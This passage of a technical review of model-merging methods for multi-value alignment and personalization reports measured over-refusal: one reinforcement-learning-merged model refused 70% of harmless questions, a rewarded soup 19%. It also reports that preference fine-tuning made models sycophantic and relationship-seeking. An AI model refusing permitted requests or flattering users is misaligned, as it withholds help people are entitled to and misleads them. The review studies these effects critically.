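In the geometric analysis, Bone Soups is nearly perfect in the middle but worse at the ends, where a specialist is the best possible model by definition. Yet in question-answering experiments, Xie and colleagues found that Bone Soups beat the specialists even at the ends. They attribute this to steadier training. A model rewarded only for factual accuracy drifted from its starting point faster and reached the early-stopping limit, while adding a second reward seemed to correct some of the first one's errors. So part of the gain probably comes from better training rather than from merging.

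The next table gives the hypervolume for each pair of rewards. Hypervolume is the area a frontier covers beyond a fixed reference point, and a larger value is better.

| Rewards | Model | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Llama-2 7B | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | Llama-2 7B | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | Llama-2 7B | 0.61 | 1.12 |
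| Factual and relevant | T5-large | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant | T5-large | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete | T5-large | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone Soups also followed requests for helpfulness and harmlessness more reliably than rewarded soups. For every pair of requests, Xie and colleagues checked whether both scores changed in the requested directions. The scores did for all pairs with Bone Soups and for 84% with rewarded soups. On the question-answering tasks, rewarded soups did as well as Bone Soups or slightly better on this measure.

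The exact recipe for $B$ seems to matter less than mixing the rewards at all. Eight other matrices, chosen at random, also beat rewarded soups on all three question-answering trade-offs. The conversion in step 2 does matter, since using the preferences directly as coefficients gave worse results than rewarded soups on one trade-off and only slightly better results on the other two. The comparison with rewarded soups may favour Bone Soups somewhat, because Xie and colleagues describe the extrapolation in step 3 only for their own method. They also used no human judges, although GPT-4's judgements matched those of the reward models on the one trade-off where they used it.

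### Preference vectors

The vectors described so far come from training a model towards a reward. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, also train a model away from the reward. For helpfulness, they use DPO to train one copy of the model on human comparisons of answers, and another copy on the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. As with Wang and colleagues' style vectors, the preference vector is the difference between the two copies' weights. Liang and colleagues make a harmlessness vector in the same way and add both vectors to the starting model, normally with a coefficient of 1.

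Swapping the answers produces changes that are much closer to opposite than those in the personality studies. In three models, the changes from the starting model towards and away from a value had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. If the two changes are equally long, 73% to 86% of each one's squared length is in the part that reverses between them, compared with at most 35% for Sun and colleagues' personality vectors.

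Liang and colleagues report that the full vectors work better than the one-sided ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full vectors gave a harmlessness score of 3.25, compared with 1.27 for the one-sided ones. But those cosines imply that the full vector is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as a one-sided vector, so the same coefficient makes a much larger change. Comparing the vectors at equal length would show whether the contrast itself helps.

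The preference vectors produced more helpful but somewhat less harmless answers than a rewarded soup. When people ranked the answers of several models, those from the preference vectors beat a rival answer on helpfulness 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the soup's. On harmlessness, the preference vectors' answers won 52% of the time and the soup's 59%. The soup also refused 19% of a set of harmless questions, while the preference vectors refused 10%.

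The two methods differ in training as well as merging, because the soup's models were trained with reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues built their own vectors with reinforcement learning, the merged Llama-3.1-8B's reward-model scores rose from 2.00 to 2.47 for helpfulness and from 3.25 to 5.93 for harmlessness. But that model refused 70% of the harmless questions. A frontier based on reward-model scores can therefore look excellent for a model that few people would want to use, and most frontiers in this literature use these scores.

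The reinforcement-learning vectors were also hard to reproduce. Across training runs with different random seeds, the changes towards helpfulness had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 and the changes away from it 0.87, but the vectors made by subtracting one from the other had a similarity of only 0.26. Training towards helpfulness and training away from it had apparently moved the model in much the same direction, so the subtraction left mostly random variation specific to each run. With DPO, the similarity between the subtracted vectors was 0.999.

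Liang and colleagues then added honesty, by which they mean recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. They also made a vector for emotionally supportive answers. The table gives reward-model scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −1.58 | −4.57 |
| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.17 | −1.92 |
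| Helpful, harmless, honest | 2.27 | 3.37 | 0.35 | −2.60 |
| Helpful, harmless, supportive | 1.04 | 2.91 | −1.86 | 6.49 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | −0.07 | 6.10 |

The row with all three vectors is the clearest evidence that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can be combined. All three scores are well above the starting model's, and adding the honesty vector also raised helpfulness, though it slightly lowered harmlessness. Supportiveness combines less well with these values, since adding it to helpfulness and harmlessness lowered honesty below the starting model's score, perhaps because comforting answers express less doubt. Each value is scored on a different scale, so we can compare scores only within a column.

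### Multi-Value Alignment

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to prevent such conflicts during training. Working with Llama-2 7B, they proceed as follows:

1. They train a LoRA adapter for one value, such as helpfulness, using ordinary DPO.
2. They train an adapter for the next value with an added penalty for statistical dependence on the adapters that already exist:

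$$\text{loss}_i=\text{DPO loss}_i+\alpha\sum_{j<i}\text{HSIC}(\varphi_i,\varphi_j).$$

3. They add the vectors to the starting model, with each coefficient anywhere from 0 to 1.
4. They score the merged models on validation prompts and keep those on the Pareto frontier.

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, detects relationships that a cosine misses. The vectors (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but each entry of the second is the square of the matching entry of the first. The penalty applies only to values trained later, so the result may depend on the order of training.

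The researchers call step 3 extrapolation because the coefficients no longer have to add up to 1. But no vector exceeds its trained strength, so the step is the ordinary addition that Ilharco and colleagues used. The table below shows what each part contributes on a set of human preferences from Anthropic.

| Version | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither part | −0.14 | 0.10 |
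| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelation only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain comes from decorrelation. This is surprising because each decorrelated vector performed about as well alone as an ordinary one, and raising the penalty weight $\alpha$ from 1 to 50 made little difference. The penalty may already have its full effect at $\alpha = 1$. But each row also shows only one model from a range of possible trade-offs, so the choice of model could affect the comparison.

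Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty as a third value and compared their method only with a rewarded soup. In a three-dimensional plot, their frontier lies beyond the soup's in most places. They give no numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Part of it may come from an even soup of three vectors using each at a third of its trained strength, while their method can use all three at full strength. They scored honesty with a reward model they had trained on the same collection of honesty data.

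They also offer a proof that independent vectors merge better. They compare two merged models that share the vector $\varphi_i$. One adds a vector $\varphi_j$ that is nearly independent of $\varphi_i$, and the other adds a more dependent vector $\varphi_j'$. They claim that the model with $\varphi_j$ always scores higher on value $i$.

The proof assumes that the reward is linear near the starting model, with gradient $g$. Under that assumption, $\varphi_i$ adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, which leaves a difference of

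$$g\cdot(\varphi_j-\varphi_j').$$

Adding a second value's vector therefore increases the gain in value $i$ if the two values agree and reduces it if they conflict. Let $g=(1,0)$ and $\varphi_i=(1,0)$, so that $g$ alone gives a gain of 1. Adding (0, 1) to $g$ leaves the gain at 1, because (0, 1) is at right angles to $\varphi_i$. Adding (0.5, 1) raises the gain to 1.5, and adding (−0.5, 1) lowers it to 0.5.

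Xu and colleagues reach their conclusion by leaving the added vector out of the calculation. They split $\varphi_i$ into a useful part minus an interfering part, and assert that the interfering part is larger when the vectors are more dependent. But $\varphi_i$ is the same vector in both mergers, so if the useful part is the same, the interfering part must be too. A linear reward also rules out interference, because under it the effects of two vectors always add. The only support for decorrelation is therefore the experimental results, which don't depend on this proof.

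### Merging models or mixing data

The obvious alternative to merging is to mix the preference data for all three values and train one model on it. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared 12 merging methods, including TIES and DARE, with 3 ways of mixing data, and concluded that merging is better. They report that their own merging method, RESM, beats mixing by 2% to 5% and earlier merging methods by 1% to 3%. If both ranges refer to the same tests, the earlier merging methods beat mixing by only about 1% to 2%.

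RESM tries to reduce the effect of noise in preference data, which Yang and colleagues think accumulates as more models are merged. It splits each layer's weight change into rank-1 components and keeps the largest 20% to 80% of them, depending on the layer. It then makes the components from different models orthogonal to reduce overlap, and gives more weight to models whose changes in that layer include more unusually large ones.

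An advantage of a few per cent would hardly settle which method to use, but the work needed to add another value might. A data mixture requires training on the whole mixture again, while preference vectors require two more DPO runs, a check that the model has kept its other values, and perhaps new coefficients.

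## Can merging serve people and groups who want different things?

Merging can fit a model to several of a person's preferences at once, such as short answers in a friendly tone, without a new training run. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users and concerns style preferences. Almost no one has tested whether merging can also serve groups that disagree about politics, religion or morals.

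### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, worked with preferences that contradict one another. They chose three dimensions with two options each:

- **Expertise:** an answer that a primary-school pupil can follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- **Informativeness:** short and to the point, or with all the background.
- **Style:** friendly and funny, or unfriendly.

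"Personalized Soups" considers three dimensions of an answer (difficulty, length and friendliness), with two options for each. It used reinforcement learning to train six copies of Tulu-7B, an instruct model, one for each option. GPT-4 stood in for human labellers and chose between answers according to one preference at a time. When a user asks for simple, short and friendly answers, the program averages the weights of the three matching copies, with coefficients that add up to 1. The three dimensions allow eight combinations. Ten dimensions would allow 1,024 combinations but require training only 20 models.

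The researchers tested six methods on 50 prompts for all eight combinations. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared answers in pairs on each dimension, and the answer that won on more dimensions won the comparison. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 judging | People judging |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Tulu-7B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on general preferences | 43.6% | 46.7% |
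| Preferences stated in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers that fit each preference | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL (one model trained on all eight combinations) | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

Both kinds of judge clearly preferred merging to prompting. But people preferred Prompted-MORL to the soup in 56% of direct comparisons. The leads over the untrained methods may also be slightly inflated, because Jang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to choose which saved copy of each trained model to test.

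The soup is easier to extend than Prompted-MORL. To add "sassy" and "sarcastic" as styles, the researchers trained two more models for the soup but had to retrain Prompted-MORL on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the soup in 59% of the comparisons that had a winner. But when GPT-4 judged only which answer was better in general, the model trained on general preferences beat the personalized ones.

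Later work let users choose a degree of a style between its two extremes. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, a 2024 paper, trained an adapter for each extreme, and the style score rose smoothly as the weights moved from one to the other. A user could then ask for fairly short answers, but would have to know which coefficient produces them.

### Working out coefficients from choices

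Most people would find it easier to say which of two stories they prefer than to give numerical weights to sixteen qualities of a story. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, propose Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which turns such choices into coefficients. It starts with a library of experts, each a LoRA adapter trained on one reward, and assumes that a person gives each reward a weight. The weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For a choice between outputs A and B, let $d$ list the differences between their reward scores, rescaled so that the largest has size 1. The person then chooses A with probability

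$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot d}{\tau}\right),$$

where a larger $\tau$ means more random choices. BPM begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights that treats all rewards alike. Each choice makes some weights more probable and others less. BPM uses the average weights under the updated distribution, called the posterior mean, as merging coefficients. Before any choices, this gives an even merge of all the experts.

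Suppose there are two experts, one for vivid stories and one for clear ones, and that each comparison is between a vivid story and one that is just as clear as the first is vivid, so $d=(1,-1)$. Let $\tau=0.5$, and suppose the person's weight on vividness is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, each equally likely beforehand. People with these weights would choose the vivid story 17%, 50% and 83% of the time, respectively.

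| Choices so far | Probability of weight 0.1 | Of 0.5 | Of 0.9 | Coefficient of the vivid expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| Vivid once | 11.2% | 33.3% | 55.5% | 0.68 |
| Vivid twice, clear once | 8.9% | 47.2% | 43.9% | 0.64 |
| Vivid three times | 0.7% | 17.7% | 81.6% | 0.82 |

The real method allows any weights and also estimates $\tau$. It can separate two rewards only if they vary independently in the pairs the person chooses between. If every vivid story is also long, the choices can't show whether the person likes vividness or length.

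Shen, Wu and colleagues tested BPM with 29 experts for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories. Language models played six or seven personas for each task, made the choices and later judged the results. The table gives BPM's win rate against other methods after 100 choices, excluding ties.

| Opponent | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
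| Even merge of all experts | 92% | 77% | 64% |
| Base model, no experts | 77% | 75% | 71% |
| Even merge, with principles inferred from the choices as a prompt | 74% | 48% | 44% |
| Merge with the best-fitting weights, no prior | 28% | 45% | 43% |
| Adapted Spectral Souping (allows negative coefficients) | 24% | 16% | 33% |
| Separate DPO training for each persona | 38% | 8% | 36% |

The choices clearly contain useful information, since BPM beat the even merge in every task with as few as 10 of them. But fitting the same formula without a prior used that information better, giving outputs that the personas liked more. This is probably because the prior pulls the coefficients towards an even merge, and 100 choices are few for 29 experts. However, BPM's coefficients varied less between samples of choices, and unlike DPO, BPM needs no training for each new person.

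Two shortcuts may also limit BPM's performance. It averages the thin LoRA matrices separately, which distorts the merge, whereas the adapted Spectral Souping adds the adapters exactly. It also uses the reward weights directly as coefficients, but the best coefficients can differ from a person's preferences, as with rewarded soups.

BPM also reports how uncertain its estimates are. In simulations that satisfied its assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 choices. Intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and contained the true values about as often, so 10 choices had hardly reduced the uncertainty.

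In the human test, one of the paper's authors judged stories in two roles, as a picture-book reader and as a magazine editor. In each role, the author preferred the model fitted to the choices made in that role. The result is encouraging, but one person deliberately playing two roles is likely to be more consistent than two ordinary users.

### Borrowing from similar users

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MTA*, infer a user's preferences from their past activity. Their method, Merge-then-Adapt, has three steps:

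1. **Build a bank.** They group users with similar histories, pick the most active user in each group and train a LoRA adapter on that user's data.
2. **Merge.** For a new user, they find the two adapters whose owners have the most similar histories and merge them in proportion to the similarity. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give coefficients of 0.57 and 0.43.
3. **Adapt.** They add the result to the model's weights and train a very small adapter on the new user's few examples.

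They tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on users with short histories. The table shows what the merge and the final adapter each contribute.

| Task | Small adapter only | Merge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing which of two papers an author cites (accuracy) | 52.5% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| Choosing the user's tag for a film (accuracy) | 29.2% | 36.1% | 44.4% |
| Predicting a product rating (average error in stars) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
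| Writing a headline (word overlap with the real one) | 0.176 | 0.237 | 0.240 |

Starting from neighbours' merged adapters worked better than training from scratch, except on citations, where every version scored close to chance. Merge-then-Adapt's lead over rival methods is much less certain. The published accuracies are consistent with test sets of 118 citation questions and 72 film questions, so it apparently beat its best rival by one question on each. Li and colleagues nevertheless report both leads as statistically significant.

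These tasks measure habits and tastes, so they provide little evidence about values. The merging rule could also work badly for people with unusual preferences, because it uses only the ratio of the two similarities. A user with similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 gets coefficients of 0.67 and 0.33, which sum to 1, so the user gets a full-strength mixture of two people they barely resemble.

### Combining personas exactly

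Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained separate adapters for a warm voice, an impersonal voice, concise answers and thorough answers. During training, an adapter writes a reply and a critic model explains how to improve it. The adapter is then trained to match the word probabilities of the frozen base model, which has the persona's description and the critique in its prompt. The adapter isn't updated when a reply needs no change.

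Once training is over, a small classifier called a router reads each request and picks the adapters. If a request calls for a voice and a level of detail, the program uses four adapters, including the two opposites. For warmth, the coefficients are

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ \text{(warm)},\qquad \tfrac14-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ \text{(impersonal)}.$$

If the warm adapter is $s+t$ and the impersonal one is $s-t$, as in the earlier discussion of contrast, their weighted sum is $\tfrac12 s+\lambda t$. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the warmth without increasing what the two adapters share. At $\lambda=1$, the warm adapter's coefficient is 0.75 and the impersonal one's is −0.25. The sum is exact because the program stores the adapters' thin matrices side by side.

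The next table shows how often a judge model preferred the combination to each of the requested adapters alone, with each tie counted as half a win. It covers the 222 of 247 combined requests for which the router picked the right pair.

| Combination | Against the voice adapter | Against the detail adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
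| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

Two of the four combinations clearly beat both of the adapters they were made from. The warm and thorough combination did no better than the thorough adapter alone, and the impersonal and concise combination hardly improved on either of its adapters.

Shen, Xia and colleagues used validation data to choose one setting of the coefficients $\lambda$ for each combination, so someone who wants a little warmth gets the same mixture as someone who wants a lot. The requests came from real people, but the researchers assigned the preferences and rewrote the requests to express them.

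### Tests with real people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger human test of personalization, though without merging. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version prompted with information about that person, a version fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, and a version fine-tuned with a learned representation of each individual.

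People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individual version was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. People's tastes in ordinary chat may be similar, or a few old ratings may not be enough to reveal the differences. If tastes are similar, personal merging coefficients would add little for most users.

GPT-4o repeated the experiment by playing each participant. It ranked the four models much as people did, but it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Simulated personas may therefore be good enough to show that one method beats another on average, but they are much weaker evidence that BPM would give a particular person the model they want.

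### Three aims of pluralism

So far the question has been whether a model suits one user. A model that serves a whole population has to deal with disagreement, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of answers that people reasonably support.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully follows a chosen group, role or value.
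- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as people in the population do.

One averaged model can miss all three. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about closing a city centre to cars, and we have a separate model for each group that matches its answers. For small weight changes, averaging the two models' weights roughly averages the scores they give each answer before those scores are turned into probabilities. Averaging the scores is the same as taking the geometric mean of the two groups' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

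| | Close it | Close it, with exemptions | Keep it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 and its model | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Group 2 and its model | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Whole population | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Model with averaged weights | 24% | 52% | 24% |

The averaged model recommends exemptions about half of the time, although only 19% of each group favours them, so it matches neither group nor the population. Like the two models it was made from, it gives one answer at a time and doesn't lay out the range of views.

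Merging on request can meet the steerable aim, because someone who asks for group 1's view gets group 1's coefficients. For the distributional aim, leaving the models unmerged and picking one at random for each conversation, with probability proportional to its group's size, would work better. In the example, this reproduces the population's answers exactly. For the Overton aim, each group's model could draft an answer and another model could combine the drafts.

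Even the steerable aim requires changing a model's answers by the right amount, as well as in the right direction. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy, the unmodified model supports it 50% of the time, and the model merged for that group supports it 95% of the time. Merging has increased the error from 10 percentage points to 35, and the model now exaggerates the group's support. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing the answers of both models with those of real members of the group.

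### Models for nations, cultures and parties

No published experiment seems to have merged models tuned to different national, religious or political groups and then tested whose values the result expressed. Researchers have trained such models, but they usually keep them apart:

- *From Surveys to Narratives*, a 2025 paper, trains one adapter for each culture and switches on the one that a question calls for.
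- *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) does much the same for five national cultures, with a router to choose the adapter. It reports that training one model on several cultures creates a trade-off between them.
- *CuMA* (2026) uses a mixture of adapters that depends on demographic information. Its hypothesis is that a single set of weights for all cultures tends towards "mean collapse", much like the averaged model in the table above.
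- *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) includes 22 country-specific versions of Qwen3.5-27B, made with adapters trained on human judgements.
- *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes a left-wing, a right-wing and a "depolarizing" model, each fine-tuned on its own texts. The depolarizing model is not an average of the other two.

*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) merges models and gains about 0.8 points of accuracy over the best single one. But the merged models are five checkpoints from training one model, and the test measures knowledge about cultures, such as their food and heritage, which groups can share while disagreeing about, for example, whether to celebrate a festival.

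A good first experiment would be to merge pairs of the 22 country adapters and compare the merged models' answers with survey results from both countries. Researchers could look especially at questions on which the countries disagree, because one answer can be both warm and brief but can't both support and oppose a law.

### Who sets the coefficients?

Letting users set the coefficients respects their judgement about what helps them. Participants in *PRISM-X* also preferred stating or demonstrating their preferences to having a system infer them from chat history or demographics. But people's immediate choices can be a poor guide to their interests. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferences made models more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these habits in short conversations, but the habits may harm them over time.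 A system that infers coefficients from people's choices would presumably strengthen these habits.

When a whole population shares a model, someone has to decide how much weight each group gets, and weighting groups by size can underrepresent minorities. If group 1 in the example were 90% of the population, 8.9% of people would answer "keep it open". A merge with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 would give that answer only 2.1% of the time. Equal coefficients protect small groups better, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weighting depends on how someone divides people into groups. Splitting one of two groups into two would raise its combined share from a half to two thirds without changing anyone's opinion.

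Weighting groups by size isn't always more accurate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, predicted a population's opinions by combining a model's answers for different demographic groups. Weighting the groups equally worked best overall, partly because the predictions were worse for larger groups. They combined answers instead of model weights, so the result may not carry over to merging.

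A model can also match a population's overall answers while getting each group's answers wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the population's 50% exactly right.

Separate models can help minorities, because a small group needs only one more adapter in the library, even if other groups outnumber it. Jang and colleagues make this argument for rare preferences. But somebody has to collect the group's data and train the adapter, and no choice of merging coefficients can supply a view that the library lacks.

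### Which values should stay fixed?

The case for fixing some values is strongest where a model's answers affect other people. One user's taste for short replies harms nobody else, but a user who sets harmlessness to zero may get help in hurting someone. Honesty is another candidate, because users can't easily check whether a model that flatters them is also misleading them. But whoever fixes a value imposes it on everyone. Cultures differ over how blunt an honest answer should be and what counts as harmful speech, so even a short list of fixed values will favour some groups.

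A developer could fix a value by keeping its vector out of the user's mixture:

$$\theta'=\theta_{\text{start}}+\varphi_{\text{fixed}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\varphi_i,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

The fixed vector keeps its full strength whatever the user chooses, unlike a value in an ordinary soup. Its effect on behaviour can still change, because the other vectors may interfere with it or contain habits that work against it. If a vector for friendliness also contains flattery, increasing it could make the model less honest even though the honesty coefficient stays the same. The developer would have to test honesty across the mixtures that users can request.

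## What do these vectors cost in ability?

Applying a single personality vector at ordinary strength seems to lower a model's scores on standard ability tests only slightly. Drops are more likely when researchers scale a vector up a lot or add several at once. But most of these tests use short questions, often multiple-choice, which a model may still answer correctly even if its longer answers have become careless.

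### Results on standard tests

Sun and colleagues tested their Llama models on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with another model's answers. With one vector, they saw no notable difference in the score at any coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0. With mixtures of five vectors, the score dropped once the coefficients added up to more than 2, which is the limit mentioned earlier.

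They plot the average score of all the models at each coefficient, which could hide the effect of a harmful vector. If one of the ten vectors lowered its model's score by 10 points and the other nine had no effect, the average would fall by only one point. They also cite a method for estimating benchmark scores from fewer questions, so they may have used a shortened AlpacaEval. If it had 100 questions and a model scored 30%, the standard error of that score would be 4.6 points. Averaging over ten models removes some of that error, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions.

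*Persona Cartography* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four measures of ability: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, TruthfulQA for resisting common misconceptions, and a judge model's ratings of coherence. It found that single adapters did little or no harm, though the abstract limits this claim to "moderate scales".

To find the upper limit of moderate scaling, the team added five adapters to Llama at random scales, one for each trait, using either its amplifier or its suppressor. MMLU accuracy fell as the sum of the five scales rose, though not very predictably. A large loss was unlikely up to a sum of about 2. Above that it was much more likely, but still depended on which adapters were combined.

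### Why the two limits of 2 are different

The two projects' similar limits may not represent similar changes to the weights, because a coefficient multiplies a vector and vectors differ in length. A coefficient of 2 moves the weights by 2 if the vector has length 1, but by 6 if it has length 3. The tests also differ, since AlpacaEval grades whole answers and MMLU only requires the model to pick an option.

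Even within one project, the total doesn't determine how far the weights move. For $n$ vectors of length 1, each added with coefficient $a$, and a cosine of $c$ between every pair, the distance is

$$a\sqrt{n+n(n-1)c}.$$

The table applies this to the settings of Sun and colleagues, assuming vectors of equal length and a cosine of 0.3 between every pair. The fourth column gives the length of the part that all the vectors share.

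| Vectors added | Total of coefficients | Distance moved | Shared part | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | no notable change |
| Five at 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.10 | no drop reported |
| Five at 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.37 | drop |

The model in the last row lost ability even though its weights moved less than those of the model in the first row. Distance alone can't explain the loss, unless the average cosine is above 0.55. The size of the shared part explains it better, because that part is largest in the last row. Perhaps too much of the common conversational style makes a model worse at following instructions, whichever traits come with it.

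Interference between the five vectors could also explain the drop. Testing a single vector at 2.5 would help decide between these explanations, because it would have as much of the shared part as the last row, without other vectors to interfere. Sun and colleagues tested single vectors only up to 2.0. Their limit for five vectors is also based on very few settings, none above 0.5 per vector.

The *Persona Cartography* adapters have roughly equal lengths, but combinations with the same total strength can still change the weights by quite different amounts. If five adapters of equal length were at right angles to one another, using one at strength 2 would move the weights by 2 adapter lengths, while using all five at 0.4 would move them by only 0.89. This may be one reason why total strength predicted accuracy poorly.

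When a character needs many traits, the strength each adapter can have depends on whether the limit applies to their total strength or to the distance they move the weights. Suppose five perpendicular adapters are just safe at a strength of 0.4 each. Twenty adapters could then have a strength of only 0.1 each if the limit applies to the total, but 0.2 each if it applies to the distance.

### Smaller losses in larger models

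*Persona Cartography* reports that larger models lost much less MMLU accuracy as the adapters' scale increased. The six models tested were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3 (8B and 32B) and Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B). Only the Qwen and Gemma models allow a comparison of sizes within one family. MMLU was the only ability test run on all six models, so the finding may not hold for mathematics or for coherence in free text.

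One possible reason is that a larger model's top answer leads the next best by a wider margin. If an edit lowers the correct option's score by 1 relative to the next best, the model's answer changes if the correct option was ahead by 0.5, but not if it was ahead by 3.

Another, less encouraging possibility is that an adapter at scale 1 disturbs a larger model less, in which case it might also change the trait less. A fairer comparison would divide the accuracy lost by the change in the trait. The team suggests that large models might safely take many more than five adapters, but leaves this as a question for later work.

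### What a lower score can mean

A model can score lower because it has lost the relevant knowledge, its text becomes incoherent, it ignores the required format, or it no longer attempts to answer correctly. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these causes. A model that can answer 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% on average.

- If an edit reduces its knowledge to 50% of the questions, the score falls to 62.5%.
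- If an edit leaves its knowledge intact but makes 10% of its replies unusable, say because it chats about the question and never picks an option, the score falls to 63%.

The second kind of failure shows up only under some scoring methods. *Persona Cartography* compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, and doesn't check the reply itself. A sociable model might put 90% on "Great", 6% on A and 4% on the other letters, and it would still be marked correct if the answer is A. This tests knowledge well, but it can't show whether a user would have received a usable answer.

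Incoherence is easier to recognize. When the team adapted its coherence judge to the old-fashioned prose of the model trained only on pre-1930 text, they told it to keep penalizing repetition loops, mixed scripts, abandoned sentences and sentences with no logical connection. Personality in weight space likewise counts looping replies as damage before interpreting any change in personality. It found looping on at least one prompt in 24 of the 72 directions described earlier. But a single looping reply was enough to flag a direction, so with 24 prompts per direction, as few as 1.4% of all replies may have looped. The model also picked the most likely token at every step, which tends to encourage repetition.

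Low effort is the hardest to classify. *Persona Cartography* asked the pre-1930 model how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit. The unmodified model wrote a paragraph recommending rival attractions, such as hunting and fishing for a man addicted to gaming. With the conscientiousness suppressor at 1.5, it explained at length that it disliked being disturbed and put its own comfort first. At 2, its entire reply was "by not going back."

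That reply is useless as advice, but it is relevant and coherent, so a coherence judge would find little wrong with it, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't have elicited it. Whether we should call it damage depends partly on what the user wanted, since someone who lowers conscientiousness has asked for a less diligent model. One way to test whether the model has lost ability is to ask again and demand a full answer with reasons. If it then gives good advice, it still has the ability and is only less inclined to use it.

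### Traits that bring carelessness with them

Users have more reason to complain if an edit to an unrelated trait makes the model careless. Most edits to Qwen3.5-4B lowered the judge's scores for conscientiousness and intellect, and *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* reports that every edit meant to suppress a trait lowered both. A user who wanted only a quieter assistant could get one that also seemed less thorough and less thoughtful.

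There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Damage.** Disturbing the weights may make the answers worse, which the judge then scores as low conscientiousness and low intellect.
- **Association.** The teacher model may write cold or withdrawn characters as careless and dull, so that the adapters learn both.
- **The judge.** A curt or unpleasant reply may get lower scores on everything, even if its content is sound.

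Damage probably plays some part, because the extraversion and agreeableness amplifiers lowered both scores too. Adding random weight changes of the same size would show how much. If they lowered the two scores equally, the traits would have little to do with the drop. Openness and conscientiousness may also be hard to separate in other models. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* needed a special technique to separate them in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct because the two traits' representations overlapped.

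These falls don't contradict the good benchmark results for Llama. A multiple-choice question takes one token to answer, so a careless model has few chances to skip steps, whereas the Qwen judge read replies of up to 512 tokens. But *Behaviour* reports only personality scores for the steered models, not accuracy, so their ability may or may not have declined along with their judged intellect. Giving the same models problems with known answers, with and without an instruction to check every step, would help to show whether it did.

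### Do similar internal signals show that reasoning is intact?

Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the original and fine-tuned models' internal signals on GSM8K problems, and from this they conclude that the vectors adjust personality "without disrupting general reasoning".

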